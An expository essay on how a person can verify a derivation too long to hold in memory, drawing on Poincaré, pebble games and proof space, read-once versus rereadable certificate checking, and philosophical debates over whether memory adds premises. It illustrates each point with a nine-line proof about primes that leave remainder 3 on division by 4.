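# Verifying a derivation too long to hold in memory: step-by-step checking and the grasp of overall structure

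## The question and Poincaré's answer

In mathematics and logic, a derivation is a finite list of lines, each of which is either an assumption or a consequence of earlier lines by a stated rule. A proof in a journal is usually a shortened derivation that omits lines a trained reader can supply. A step check is a check of whether one line follows from the lines it cites, without regard to the rest. Most step checks are easy. But some derivations run to many thousands of lines, too many for anyone to keep in mind together, so a person has to check them piece by piece and never has the whole argument in view.

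If a derivation's assumptions are true and every line follows from the lines it cites, then the conclusion is true, whether or not anyone has grasped the argument as a whole. But a checker has to carry results from one step to another, and people forget. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré said he could not do an addition without a mistake, yet he could follow long proofs, which he attributed to an intuition of the order of their steps. This leaves open whether seeing the whole only makes checking easier or also gives the checker a further reason to believe the result.

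### A nine-line example

Every prime other than 2 leaves a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 4. For example, 5, 13 and 17 leave remainder 1, while 3, 7 and 11 leave remainder 3. A nine-line argument in the style of Euclid proves that infinitely many primes leave remainder 3.

| Line | Statement | Uses lines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assume that only finitely many primes leave remainder 3 on division by 4, and let p₁, …, pₙ be all of them. | (assumption) |
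| 2 | Let N = 4·p₁···pₙ − 1. | 1 |
| 3 | N leaves remainder 3 on division by 4. | 2 |
| 4 | N is odd and greater than 1, so N is a product of odd primes. | 2 |
| 5 | Every odd prime leaves remainder 1 or 3 on division by 4. | none |
| 6 | If several numbers all leave remainder 1 on division by 4, so does their product. | none |
| 7 | Some prime factor q of N leaves remainder 3 on division by 4. | 3, 4, 5, 6 |
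| 8 | q is one of p₁, …, pₙ, so q divides N + 1 as well as N, and therefore divides 1. | 1, 2, 7 |
| 9 | No prime divides 1, so the assumption is false, and infinitely many primes leave remainder 3. | 1, 8 |

Line 3 holds because N is one less than a multiple of 4. Line 6 holds because (4a + 1)(4b + 1) = 4(4ab + a + b) + 1, and repeating the calculation covers products of more than two factors. Line 7 is proved by contradiction. If every prime factor of N left remainder 1, then by line 6 N would too, which contradicts line 3. So some prime factor leaves a different remainder, which must be 3 by line 5. Line 4 relies on a theorem not on the list, that every whole number greater than 1 is a product of primes.

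N need not be prime. If 3, 7 and 11 were the whole list, N would be 4·231 − 1 = 923, which is 13·71. The factor 13 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, but 71 leaves remainder 3 and is not on the list.

The right-hand column has enough information to draw a dependency graph, with an arrow from each line to every line that uses it. This graph has twelve arrows. Four end at line 7, and line 1 has arrows to lines 2, 8 and 9. No arrow ends at line 5 or line 6, so they could swap places or move to the top of the list and the proof would still be valid.

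The list and the graph are written records, so they stay complete on the page whatever the reader is thinking about. Her working memory holds only the few items she can keep in mind and use at one moment. When she checks line 8, she needs lines 1, 2 and 7. The rest can stay on the page, provided she can find it again and reads it in the same sense as before.

### What a check is for

Someone who only wants to know whether the conclusion is true could skip these nine lines. Dirichlet proved a far more general theorem about primes in 1837, and anybody who accepts it already knows that infinitely many primes leave remainder 3.

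She may instead want to know whether this particular argument is valid, meaning that the conclusion follows from the assumptions by the steps on the page. A valid argument from true assumptions also shows that its conclusion is true. But a true conclusion doesn't show that the argument is valid, because a gap in line 7 would invalidate the proof without making the theorem false.

Or she may want to understand why the argument works. A reader who understands it can explain the minus sign in line 2. Line 8 would also hold with a plus sign, but only the minus sign makes N leave remainder 3, and a number with that remainder cannot be a product of primes that all leave remainder 1. She can also see why the recipe fails for the primes that leave remainder 1. Suppose 5 were the only one. Then 4·5 + 1 is 21, which leaves remainder 1, but 21 is 3·7, and both factors leave remainder 3. A person could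 check all nine lines correctly without understanding any of this. Poincaré too thought that confirming every operation in a proof falls short of understanding it.

Distinguishing these aims matters because a method of checking can serve one well and do nothing for another. By trusting Dirichlet, a reader can learn that the result is true without learning anything about the nine lines. Checking each of the nine steps shows that the derivation is valid, but the reader may still not understand it.

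### Why long proofs go wrong

Poincaré (1854–1912) worked so widely in mathematics, physics and philosophy that people have called him the last polymath (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Henri Poincaré*, 2013). On 23 May 1908 he lectured to a psychological institute in Paris on how mathematicians invent. The lecture also became a chapter of his book *Science and Method*. The printed text, *L'invention mathématique* (Poincaré, 1908), opens by asking how mistakes get into mathematics, which appeals only to rules of logic that every sound mind accepts. Some very fine minds never stumble in the short reasonings of ordinary life, yet cannot follow or repeat a long demonstration without error, although it consists only of short reasonings of the same kind.

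Poincaré answers that errors get in between the steps. In a long series of syllogisms, where the conclusions of some serve as premises for others, a reader can grasp each syllogism and runs little risk of error in passing from its premises to its conclusion. But some time may pass between when she first meets a proposition as a conclusion and when she meets it again as a premise, and by then she may have forgotten it. Worse, in his view, she may have forgotten what it means, and so replace it with a slightly different proposition, or keep the same words but give them a slightly different meaning.

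The nine lines are long enough to show this. Suppose a reader understands line 1 correctly, but by line 8 she remembers p₁, …, pₙ as a list of all the primes. Line 8 still looks fine to her, and even easier than it should, because on her version any prime factor of N is on the list and she doesn't need line 7. She reaches line 9 satisfied, but she has checked a proof that there are infinitely many primes, which is a weaker theorem. None of her inferences was bad, and looking back at the page would help only if she read line 1 afresh instead of recognizing the words and moving on.

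Poincaré gave a similar account of rules. A mathematician proves a rule before using it, and while the proof is fresh he knows exactly what the rule means and where it applies. Later he relies on memory and applies the rule mechanically. If his memory fails, he may apply it wrongly, just as people make arithmetic mistakes because they have forgotten their multiplication table. The theorem behind line 4 is such a rule, and few people who read the nine lines will have its proof in mind.

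If that were the whole story, Poincaré argued, mathematical talent would come down to a very reliable memory or a prodigious power of attention. It would resemble the talent of a whist player who remembers which cards have fallen, or of a chess player who holds many combinations in his head, and good mathematicians would be good at chess and sums. Carl Friedrich Gauss was both a geometer of genius and a precocious, accurate calculator, but Poincaré considered him the exception. Poincaré said that he himself would have made a very bad chess player. He would see that a move exposed him to some danger, reject several other moves for other reasons, and then play the first one, having forgotten the danger.

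Poincaré said the same memory did not fail him in a difficult proof, where he thought most chess players would get lost, because the general course of the reasoning guided it. A proof consists of syllogisms in a certain order, and he held that this order matters much more than the syllogisms themselves. If he had a feeling for the order, and so saw the reasoning as a whole at a glance, he need not fear forgetting any part of it, because each part would take its place without any effort of memory.

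"Order" here should mean roughly what the dependency graph records, together with some sense of what each part is for. The numbering of the lines is not enough, since lines 5 and 6 can trade places without affecting the proof. Poincaré also hinted at how a sense of this order could spare the memory. When he repeated a proof he had learned, it seemed to him that he could have invented it. He allowed that this might be an illusion, but said that even then he reinvented the proof as he went along. On that account, he partly reconstructs a proof where another person would have to recall it. Someone who knows that N is there to force a factor with remainder 3 can forget line 6 completely and still recover it, because she will notice at line 7 that she needs a fact about products and can work out which one.

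Poincaré is describing only his own mind here. In *Poincaré's Philosophy of Mathematics*, an Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, Janet Folina points out that many of his philosophical papers began as speeches to audiences that included few philosophers, that he meant partly to entertain, and that the papers now look rather loose. It would therefore be unwise to rely heavily on a single phrase.

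### An aid to memory, or a reason to believe

On a modest reading of the passage, the intuition of order helps a checker have the right premise available, in the right sense, when a step needs it, but only the step checks certify the derivation. This reading fits *Intuition and Logic in Mathematics*, a chapter of *The Value of Science*, where Poincaré (1905) assigned demonstration to logic, "which alone can give certainty", and invention to intuition. He had already drawn the same division in a 1900 congress lecture, *Du rôle de l'intuition et de la logique en mathématiques*.

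He had examples of intuition going wrong. Some continuous functions have no derivative, yet it once seemed evident that every continuous curve has a tangent, because people picture a curve as a thin band, and a thin straight band can always lie along a thin curved one. The early argument for Dirichlet's principle, on which many theorems of mathematical physics rest, was that a certain integral can never vanish and must therefore have a minimum. As stated, this is a bad inference, since a quantity can stay above zero without reaching a lowest value. But anyone who pictured the function as an electric potential settling into equilibrium might well have accepted it, and Poincaré suspected that a geometrical version could still deceive many readers. Mathematicians later proved the principle by rigorous and very long reasoning.

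The 1908 lecture is just as cautious about sudden ideas. A feeling of absolute certainty comes with them, Poincaré said, and often it misleads without being any less vivid, so that the mathematician finds out only when he tries to set the proof on its feet. The lecture also describes people who have little feeling for order but an uncommon memory and great powers of attention. They learn the details by heart one after another, and they can understand mathematics and sometimes apply it, though they cannot create any. If a good memory can stand in for the intuition of order when it comes to following a proof, then in that task the two would seem to be doing the same job. (The remark sits awkwardly with the 1905 chapter, in which a person who can repeat every operation of a proof from memory has still not understood it. Folina's warning about loose wording seems apt.)

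On a bolder reading of the passage, seeing how the parts of an argument fit together is itself evidence for the conclusion, in addition to the step checks and perhaps even when some steps remain unchecked. This reading has some support too, since it would be odd to call order much more important than the steps if it were only a way of remembering them. In the 1905 chapter, Poincaré also wrote of rare mathematicians who "perceive at a glance the general plan of a logical edifice" and can advance without fear of deceiving themselves.

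That last remark is the best support for the bolder reading, but it leaves a gap. Poincaré credited the glance at the whole to the intuition of pure number and of pure logical forms, and he held that only the intuition of pure number cannot deceive. He thought these mathematicians were safe because they do without the imagination, which is fallible. But his argument for trusting the intuition of pure number covered less than the plan of a proof. As Folina explains, this intuition is the mind's insight into its own power to conceive of repeating an act indefinitely, and Poincaré used it to justify mathematical induction: if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every whole number has it. Such an intuition justifies one rule of inference. It is hard to see how it could also assure a reader that the four hundred steps of a particular proof fit together, and Poincaré thought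 that most people would get dizzy if they tried to see far by pure intuition alone.

In *Poincaré against the logicians*, Michael Detlefsen (1992) offers a deeper reason for thinking that intuition was more to Poincaré than a memory aid. On his reading, Poincaré believed that genuinely mathematical proof requires reasoning that is not purely logical. Detlefsen traces this belief to a principle of epistemic conservation: an inference can extend knowledge of a given type only if the inference is itself knowledge of that type. Someone who accepts each line of a proof on logical grounds alone would therefore not come to know the theorem mathematically. This may well be right about Poincaré, but it concerns the kind of knowledge the checker gains, and a person could have the right kind of insight into a proof and still have overlooked a false line in it.

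The modest reading therefore fits the 1908 passage better. Poincaré asked why people make mistakes in long proofs, answered that they forget, and used the sense of order to explain why he forgot less. The bolder claim is still defensible if it doesn't promise certainty. Poincaré also said that the conviction that comes with a sudden idea is usually not deceptive, and a feeling that is usually right counts as evidence, even if it falls well short of proof. But he was talking about his own ideas, and it is a further step to say the same about a reader's impression of somebody else's argument.

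Suppose a reader has the nine lines, the dependency graph and plenty of time, but no sense of how the argument fits together. On the modest reading, where the intuition of order only helps the memory, she needs nothing more to establish the theorem, since she can look up each premise whenever she wants it. A second reader sees the plan at once (build N, let the remainders force a factor, show that the factor cannot be on the list) but has not checked line 6. On the modest reading, her grasp of the plan gives her no reason yet to believe the theorem, but on the bolder one it already gives her some reason to expect that line 6 is correct or that someone could repair it. How good a reason depends on how often an argument with a plan that clear contains a false line, and Poincaré had no figures for that.

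## How much a line-by-line checker must hold at once

A checker who cannot look back at earlier lines must remember every line that a later step will use, or work it out again when she needs it. Computer scientists use a one-player game to count how many lines she has to hold at once. They first used it to study programs, where the same problem arises when a calculation has more intermediate results than the processor has storage cells.

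### Pebbles on nine lines

The board is a dependency graph, and a pebble on a line means that the checker now holds that line in memory. She may put a pebble on a line when every line it uses has one, so a line that uses no others, such as an assumption, can take a pebble at any time. She may also remove any pebble at any time, which means forgetting the line. The game ends when the last line has a pebble. *New Wine into Old Wineskins* (Nordström, 2015) measures memory by the largest number of pebbles on the board at any moment. The number of moves stands for time.

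On the nine-line proof about primes that leave remainder 3, the most economical play goes like this:

| Move | Lines held afterwards | Number held |
|---|---|---|
| Place 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Place 2 | 1, 2 | 2 |
| Forget 1, place 3 | 2, 3 | 2 |
| Place 4 | 2, 3, 4 | 3 |
| Forget 2, place 5 | 3, 4, 5 | 3 |
| Place 6 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 4 |
| Place 7 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 5 |
| Forget 3 to 6, place 1 again | 1, 7 | 2 |
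| Place 2 again | 1, 2, 7 | 3 |
| Place 8 | 1, 2, 7, 8 | 4 |
| Forget 2 and 7, place 9 | 1, 8, 9 | 3 |

Four pebbles are not enough, because line 7 uses four lines and all of them must be on the board when its own pebble goes down. Five are enough if the checker derives lines 1 and 2 twice, which makes eleven placements for nine lines. If she repeats no work, she has to keep lines 1 and 2 in mind while she checks lines 3 to 7, and she holds as many as seven lines at once. If she keeps one of the two and repeats the other, she needs six.

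Smaller steps reduce the maximum number of lines a checker must hold at once. Suppose the writer splits line 7 in three. Lines 5 and 6 together show that a product of odd primes leaves remainder 1 if none of them leaves remainder 3. With line 4, this shows that if no prime factor of N leaves remainder 3, then N leaves remainder 1. Line 7 then follows from this and line 3. The proof now has eleven lines, but no step uses more than three others, and a checker who starts with lines 5 and 6 can finish with four pebbles, repeating only line 1.

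Real readers can also take a lemma on trust, carry on, and come back to it later. A version of the game allows for this with white pebbles. The checker may place a white pebble on any empty line without having its premises, but she can remove it only when all of its premises have pebbles. This gains nothing on the nine lines, since she must still have pebbles on line 7 and its four premises at the same time. On other graphs, white pebbles can reduce the number needed, but if a graph needs s pebbles with white ones allowed, the ordinary game never needs more than a constant times s², a result Nordström credits to Meyer auf der Heide.

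### Chains, trees and the worst case

In a chain where each line uses only the line before it, two pebbles are enough, however long the chain is. The checker derives each new line and then forgets the old one.

The next simplest shape is a balanced binary tree, in which each line rests on two others, down through h levels to 2ʰ starting lines. The checker can finish one half of the tree, keep only its conclusion, and then do the other half, so each extra level adds one pebble. Since a tree with one level needs three pebbles, a tree with h levels needs at most h + 2. A proof with 1,024 starting lines has 2,047 lines in total and can be checked with twelve pebbles.

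No strategy uses fewer than h + 2 pebbles. A path from a starting line up to the conclusion is clear if it has no pebbles on it. Every path is clear at the beginning and none is at the end, so some move blocks the last clear path for good. That move must put a pebble on a starting line, because any other line can take a pebble only if the lines just below it already have them, and then the path would not have been clear. A side branch joins this path at each of the h levels above the starting line, and each branch must contain a pebble, or some path through it would still be clear. With the new pebble, that makes at least h + 1. If there are no others, the checker cannot remove any of them without clearing a path again, so her next move must add another, which brings the total to h + 2.

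Twelve pebbles are enough only if the checker takes the lines in the right order. A checker who went through all 1,024 starting lines before combining any would hold 1,025 lines at once. The same steps, each equally easy, can therefore require holding a dozen lines or a thousand, depending on their order. This gives Poincaré's remark about order an exact sense, though one he can hardly have had in mind. It fits the modest reading of his remark, which takes it to be about an aid to memory.

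Most proofs use some lines more than once, so they are neither chains nor trees. *On Time Versus Space* (Hopcroft, Paul and Valiant, 1977), a study of how much memory a computation of a given length needs, proves a general bound for these. If no line uses more than some fixed number of others, a constant times n/log n pebbles are enough for any graph of n lines. (Logarithms here are to base 2, so log n is about 20 when n is a million.) In the same year, Paul and two colleagues showed that the bound is the best possible by constructing graphs that need that many.

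In the worst case, then, a checker saves very little memory and may have to do far more work to save it. Ignoring the constant, n/log n is about 50,000 for a proof of a million lines. To hold so few, she may have to forget lines and derive them again, which may require rederiving other lines first. If every repeated line requires two more repetitions one level down, then after thirty levels she is repeating about a billion of them. Nordström reports that reducing memory from n to n/log n can make the number of moves grow exponentially, and that for some graphs this is unavoidable. Lengauer and Tarjan showed that with a suitable constant times n/log log n pebbles, which is about 230,000 for a million lines ignoring the constant, the number of moves can always stay polynomial, meaning below some fixed power of n. With a smaller constant, there are graphs for which it cannot.

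A modest reduction in pebbles can also sharply increase the number of moves. *Time-space trade-offs in a pebble game*, a note in *Acta Informatica*, describes graphs of n lines, each using at most two others, that a player can finish in n moves with a certain multiple of √n pebbles. With a somewhat smaller multiple, the player can still finish, but the number of moves needed is exponential in √n.

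People built these graphs to be difficult, and a proof written for human readers probably requires a checker to hold less at once. Still, she can't count on finding the best order by herself, because computing the smallest number of pebbles for a given graph is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

### The blackboard

The pebble game takes one derivation as given. Another proof of the same theorem might be less demanding to check, and a measure called proof space takes this into account. Nordström (2013), in *Pebble Games, Proof Complexity, and Time-Space Trade-offs*, explains it with a blackboard. At each step one may copy an assumption onto the board, write something that follows by a rule from what is on the board, or erase a line. The space of a proof is the largest number of lines on the board at any moment, and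 the space of a theorem is the smallest space among all its proofs in the system.

The best-studied case is a system called resolution. Its lines are "or" statements about variables that can be true or false, and its one rule takes "B or x" and "C or not x" to "B or C". A proof starts from statements that cannot all be true together and ends in a contradiction. The bound of 1977 carries over, so anything with a resolution proof of L lines also has one that fits on a board of order L/log L lines. Whether short proofs always allow much smaller boards was unclear until 2008, when Eli Ben-Sasson and Nordström showed that some statements with a proof of L lines need a board of order L/log L lines whichever resolution proof one chooses. They constructed these statements by writing the rules of the pebble game on a difficult graph as logical formulas and modifying the formulas slightly. So for some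 theorems, at least in this rather weak system, no rewriting of the proof will reduce the memory needed below that size.

In "tree-like" proofs, where each line can be used only once, a limit on length implies a limit on space, much as the height of a tree limited the pebbles. But a line needed twice must be written twice, so the nine lines become fifteen, with line 1 written five times and line 2 three times.

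Both measures count lines regardless of their length. Nordström has a separate measure, total space, that counts the symbols on the board. Length matters quite a lot for a human reader, since even in the example, line 8 is more to keep in mind than line 5.

### What a page changes

The n/log n bound and the exponential repetition apply only to a checker who has to rederive whatever she has forgotten. If she has the proof on paper, she can look it up. Once she has checked line 2, she can reread it at line 8 without checking it again. She checks each of the nine steps once and never needs to hold in mind more than one step and the lines it uses. That is five lines at step 7, and it would be at most three in a proof of nine million lines if no step used more than two others.

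A machine needs even less memory. It can compare a step with its premises symbol by symbol, moving back and forth in the text, so it only has to remember the places it is comparing. Marking one of n places takes about log n bits, so twenty bits are enough to mark a place in a text of a million symbols. Complexity theorists treat memory proportional to log n as a natural definition of small memory because it has room for a fixed number of place-markers and counters, but not for a copy of the text.

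What can such a checker verify? The answer depends on whether she may turn back, and two classes of problems describe it.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a certificate, a text whose length and checking time are polynomial in the size of the problem. Whether a given statement has a derivation of at most n lines is such a problem, if n itself counts towards the problem's size, because the derivation is the certificate.

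NL is the class of problems for which a checker with logarithmic memory can verify a "yes" answer while reading the certificate only once, from left to right. Lecture notes from the University of Edinburgh (2025) describe this checker as a machine with three tapes. One holds the problem, which the machine can reread freely, one is the small working memory, and the last holds the certificate and only moves forward. The standard example is whether a route exists from one point to another in a network of one-way streets. The certificate lists the turns, and Bun (2023) explains in *Lecture Notes 8* that the checker can verify them while storing only the current point and the number of steps taken.

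Logarithmic memory is enough to check certificates for every problem in NP if the checker may reread the certificate. A University of Washington exercise asks students to prove this, and another by Reyzin (2023) makes the same point by replacing the read-once tape with an ordinary one. Suppose the problem is to decide whether a thousand variables can be set to meet five thousand conditions, each requiring at least one of three variables to have a specified value. The certificate lists a value for each variable. The checker takes the conditions one at a time and goes back to the certificate to look up the three values each condition needs, using a few place-markers of about ten bits each. A machine with logarithmic memory can translate every other problem in NP into one of this kind.

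A checker who hears the values once is in trouble by condition 4,000, when she needs variable 17 and it has long gone by. She could store all thousand values, but that is far more than a few place-markers. The writer could instead repeat the value of variable 17 beside every condition that mentions it. Then he might give it as true in one place and false in another, and she has no room to keep track of what he said before. Letting her hear the certificate twice would not help either, nor would any fixed number of hearings. A read-once checker can imitate two readings by running them side by side, if the certificate starts by announcing what state the first reading will end in. So the power comes from being able to turn back whenever a step calls for it. (Nobody has proved that NL is smaller than NP, though few people doubt it.)

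Someone listening to a lecture is in nearly the same position as a checker who can read the proof only once. When the speaker says "recall that q divides N", she often can't tell whether he proved exactly that half an hour ago. Poincaré's careless reader recalls a proposition in a slightly different form, which is the same error as giving one variable two values in a certificate. A reader with the page in front of her can avoid this error if she turns back to check.

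### Square-root memory

Hopcroft, Paul and Valiant showed that a computation of t steps can be carried out in memory of order t/log t, with no record of the intermediate results. This was the best general bound for almost fifty years, until *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (Williams, 2025) lowered it to order √(t log t). For a million steps, the new bound reduces the figure from about 50,000 to about 4,500, ignoring constants. It applies to multitape Turing machines, a standard mathematical model of a computer with several tapes for memory.

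Williams cuts the computation into blocks of b steps. Each block depends on only a few earlier ones, which gives a dependency graph of about t/b blocks. He unfolds this graph into a tree of about that height, in which each node has a value of roughly b bits. The obvious way to evaluate the tree stores a value at every level, which takes (t/b)·b = t bits and saves no memory. But James Cook and Ian Mertz had found in 2024 a way to evaluate such a tree with memory of order b + (t/b)·log b. Their procedure reuses the same b bits at every level and stores only about log b additional bits per level. The two terms balance when b is about √(t log t), which gives the bound. Shalunov (2025), in *Improved Bounds on the Space Complexity of Circuit Evaluation*, proved a similar result for circuits, networks in which each gate computes one bit from earlier ones. A circuit of s gates needs memory of order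 √(s log s). This result is the closest to the case of a derivation, since a circuit is itself a dependency graph.

The Cook–Mertz procedure doesn't show that a person could check a million-line proof by remembering a few thousand lines, because it turns the values into polynomials and works with those instead of the lines. According to Williams, it "definitely breaks space lower bounds for pebbling", so it uses less memory than any pebbling strategy could. It also takes time exponential in b for each block, and when b is 4,500, that is more operations than any computer could ever perform. Williams also did not know how to extend the result to machines that can jump to any place in their memory, unless one can work out in advance which places they will visit.

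*Polynomial-Time Almost Log-Space Tree Evaluation by Catalytic Pebbling* (2026) continues the work on trees. Even a polynomial-time method for tree evaluation would not by itself make Williams's simulation practical, because the input includes a table for each node that lists the node's value for every combination of inputs, and such a table is already exponentially long in b. The question is less pressing for a checker who has the proof on paper, because logarithmic memory is already enough for her.

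### Records that may have changed

The reassuring results about checking on paper assume that the checker finds the same text whenever she looks back. But a co-author may weaken lemma 4 after the checker has verified the theorem that uses it, or the checker may be relying on notes that she copied wrongly.

Blum, Evans and colleagues (1991), in *Checking the correctness of memories*, asked what a checker can do with a small memory she trusts and a large one she doesn't. They treated the large memory as if an adversary controlled it. She stores entries there and wants to catch any wrong answer with high probability when she retrieves them. One standard method uses fingerprints, which are short numbers computed from a text so that it is very hard to find two texts with the same one. She takes a fingerprint of each entry, then of each pair of fingerprints, and so on up to a single one at the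 top, which she keeps in her trusted memory. To verify one entry among a million, she recomputes the twenty or so fingerprints between it and the top. An old version of lemma 4 will fail this test even if it was once correct, because the top fingerprint has changed since.

In this setting the checker must get either the right entry or a warning. Boyle, Komargodski and Vafa proved in *Memory Checking Requires Logarithmic Overhead* that, with a small trusted memory, the number of look-ups for each request must grow roughly as the logarithm of the size of the store. This is little extra work for a computer, but a person would find twenty look-ups for every premise intolerable, and in practice she trusts the journal.

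Fingerprints can only detect changes to the text. The reader who misremembered line 1 as a list of all the primes would have passed any memory check, because no symbol on the page had changed.

### Proofs that name their premises

A page that never changes helps little if the checker doesn't know where to look. Most published proofs use "hence" or "by the above", and the checker has to work out which lines are meant. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport ran into this problem while proving that computer systems behave correctly. He recalled in *How to Write a Proof* that he began with the usual sequence of lemmas in prose and formulas, and soon could not keep track of what he had and hadn't proved.

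Lamport's remedy, in *How to Write a 21st Century Proof* (2011), is to write proofs as a hierarchy, which he says makes it harder to prove things that are not true. The top level is a short list of numbered steps. Each step has its own proof underneath, written the same way, until the steps are small enough to check directly. Every step lists the assumptions and earlier steps it uses. For the nine lines, the top level would have the definition of N, the claim that some prime factor q leaves remainder 3, the claim that q divides 1, and the contradiction. Lines 3 to 6 would go under the claim about the remainder, and a reader who has checked them would not need to look at them again.

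In pebbling terms, this determines which steps the reader can forget. No step outside a sub-proof may cite a step inside it, so at any point she can need only earlier steps in the current list and in the lists that enclose it. With seven steps to a list and four levels, a proof has 2,401 steps at the bottom level. Each of these can use at most 24 earlier steps, plus the assumptions in force, and cites the few it does use. Researchers have since asked language models to cite their premises in a similar way when writing out their reasoning.

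Lamport's evidence that this prevents errors is mostly his own experience over twenty years, and few mathematicians have tested it. He presented the method at a celebration of the mathematician Richard Palais's 60th birthday and again at his 80th. In a note about *How to Write a 21st Century Proof*, he reported that the second audience was much calmer than the first, but still not ready to try it. Mathematicians are probably reluctant partly because a structured proof is longer and requires the author to do work otherwise left to readers.

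### What no pebble stands for

A check that needs little memory can still take a long time. At a minute a line, eight hours a day and no days off, one person would need nearly six years to check a million lines, even if she never had to hold more than three of them in memory at once. Specially written certificates, known as probabilistically checkable proofs, let a checker sample a few places instead, but nobody writes ordinary proofs in that form. The pebble game also leaves out mistakes in checking a step, which she would very likely make over nearly six years.

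The graph also has no arrow for a premise that the writer left out. A blog summary of Lamport's paper, also called *How to write a 21st Century Proof* (2015), quotes his example of a missing condition that a set must not be empty. He wrote that this omission is trivial in a mathematical theorem but can mean a serious bug in an algorithm. The nine lines have a similar gap. Line 1 supposes a finite list of primes p₁, …, pₙ without saying that the list is non-empty. If it is empty, line 2 multiplies no numbers, and the proof works only because mathematicians take such a product to be 1. N is then 3, a prime that leaves remainder 3, so the argument goes through. No line states this convention, so a checker could follow every arrow in the graph without thinking of it.

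Steps marked "obvious" can take more memory to check than the pebble count shows. Line 6 has no arrows coming in and takes a single pebble, although its proof needs some algebra and an induction on the number of factors. Line 4 depends on a theorem that is not on the list. If the writer had included its proof, the graph would be larger, and the point that needs the most pebbles might be somewhere else. The kernel of a proof assistant, the small part of the program that checks the steps, does not accept "obvious" as a reason. A human checker has to fill in the missing lines herself, using memory that the pebble count did not include, or trust the writer.

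## What forgetting and small errors do to a long argument

When a reader at line 8 of a proof uses line 2 without checking it again, she can reread the line, but she has to rely on her memory of having found it correct, or of having put a tick in the margin. By the end of a long derivation, her support for the conclusion consists almost entirely of checks she made earlier. Even if she made no mistakes, it is fair to ask whether she still has good reason to believe the conclusion. And if the derivation has thousands of steps, she may well have made a mistake somewhere.

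### Going through the chain faster

René Descartes tried to reduce reliance on memory. In *Rules for the Direction of the Mind*, which he left unfinished in the late 1620s, he compared a long deduction to a chain. We know that the last link connects to the first, although we cannot see all the links between them at once and only remember going over them one by one.

Descartes's remedy, in Rule VII, was to run through the whole chain several times in one continuous movement of thought, until he could pass from the first link to the last so quickly that he hardly relied on memory and seemed to see the whole chain at once. He also wanted an orderly enumeration, a review that leaves nothing out. Rule XI recommends much the same exercise to anyone who draws a conclusion from several simple truths, who should run over them without a break, think about how they are related, and grasp as many as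 possible at once. Descartes thought this would make the person's knowledge much more certain.

The exercise can refresh a fading premise, and a second look may catch a slip. But the reader still has to remember earlier steps, though for less time. At two steps a second, she takes more than three minutes to get from the first of four hundred steps to the last. Even Descartes's small example, that 2 and 2 come to the same as 3 and 1, has successive steps. One has to see that each pair makes 4, and then that the two sums are therefore equal.

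Speed may also come from familiarity. After ten readings she may know the steps so well that she recites them without checking them.

In Rule VI, Descartes made a more promising suggestion, that the task is less to remember the connections than to become able to discern them immediately when needed. Poincaré similarly remarked that he reinvented a proof as he repeated it. A reader who can see afresh why line 6 holds does not need to remember having proved it. But she can do this for only a few lines at a time, so in a long derivation she will still have to take most of the earlier lines as settled.

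### Does memory add a premise?

Philosophers call knowledge a priori if its justification does not depend on experience, and mathematics is the usual example. The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm thought long proofs were an exception. In a 1977 passage quoted in *Can A Priori Justified Belief Be Extended Through Deduction?*, he argued that a person who has to rely on memory during a demonstration is using premises about what she happens to remember. These are facts about her that could have been otherwise. She may have "demonstrative knowledge" of the conclusion in a broad sense, but not an a priori demonstration of it.

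Tyler Burge disagreed in *Content Preservation* (1993). He began from Descartes's chain and distinguished relying on memory from using premises about memory. All reasoning takes time, so even a two-line argument relies on memory, but it does not follow that all reasoning contains premises about the past. At line 8 of the proof about primes, the reader uses the statement that N = 4·p₁···pₙ − 1. This premise is about numbers, not about whether she checked it ten minutes ago, and a reader with a worse memory would use the same premise.

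On Burge's account, memory keeps a belief available together with whatever justified it, and adds no justification of its own. The force of the original justification does not even depend on how reliable memory is, according to the summary of his view in *Is verbal communication a purely preservative process?* (1998), a critical reply. This is easier to accept given a distinction that Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Cognition through Understanding*, a review of his collected papers, describes as central to his work. A person has a justification when she can cite reasons, but she may also have an entitlement, which is a right to hold a belief without being able to cite any. She can be entitled to use line 2 although she has nothing to say in defence of her memory. (Burge later applied similar reasoning to proofs by computer.)

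David Christensen and Hilary Kornblith attacked this view in *Testimony, Memory and the Limits of the A Priori*. They argued that remembering is partly reconstruction, so every inference relies partly on justification from experience. Frise (2017), in *Preservationism in the Epistemology of Memory*, also draws on cognitive psychology to argue against the thesis that a belief justified when formed and kept in memory stays justified unless something counts against it. He calls this thesis an unchallenged orthodoxy and poses three dilemmas for it. He distinguishes it from the claim that memory never creates justification, since one can accept either and reject the other.

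Poincaré's forgetful reader, who recalls p₁, …, pₙ as a list of all the primes, shows a limit of Burge's answer. Her memory has not preserved line 1, so it cannot have preserved her justification for it. Burge can reply that his principle covers only memories that keep their content, but to her the false memory feels the same as a true one. His principle describes the justification a reader has if her memory worked, but not how often memory works.

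The alternatives have their own difficulties, especially the view that only a person's present state can justify her beliefs. *Can A Priori Justified Belief Be Extended Through Deduction?* considers a version in which a belief that is not self-evident is justified only if the believer can now call to mind an obviously valid argument for it, with premises that meet the same standard. To be justified in believing a theorem, she would need to have the whole proof available at once, which nobody does after a long derivation.

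She could use a shorter argument, that the axioms are true and that if they are true, so is the theorem. But the second premise is as hard to establish as the theorem was. Or she could argue that she seems to remember deriving the theorem and would not seem to remember it unless she had. This argument again relies on premises from experience, and on the strictest version of the view she would need a proof that her memory is reliable, which nobody seems to have. Nobody would then be justified in believing a theorem with a long proof, and the paper points out that even with a short proof, the justification would last only while the proof was still in mind.

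Anyone who thinks mathematicians know such theorems must therefore accept that past checking provides some justification. Burge explains how it could do so without adding lines to the proof, and he seems right about that. But whether the resulting knowledge is a priori or partly empirical does not affect how often the reader is wrong.

### One step in a thousand

Suppose each step of an n-step derivation still has a chance e of being wrong after one reader has checked it, and that these errors are independent. The chance that all n steps are right is then (1 − e)ⁿ.

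If the error rate e is 1/1000 per step, the chance that a derivation contains no error falls below 50 per cent at 693 steps. It is 37 per cent at 1,000 steps and 0.0045 per cent, or about one in 22,000, at 10,000 steps. The rate of 1/1000 is only an illustration, but a reader who is right 999 times out of 1,000 is accurate by most standards and still far too unreliable for derivations this long.

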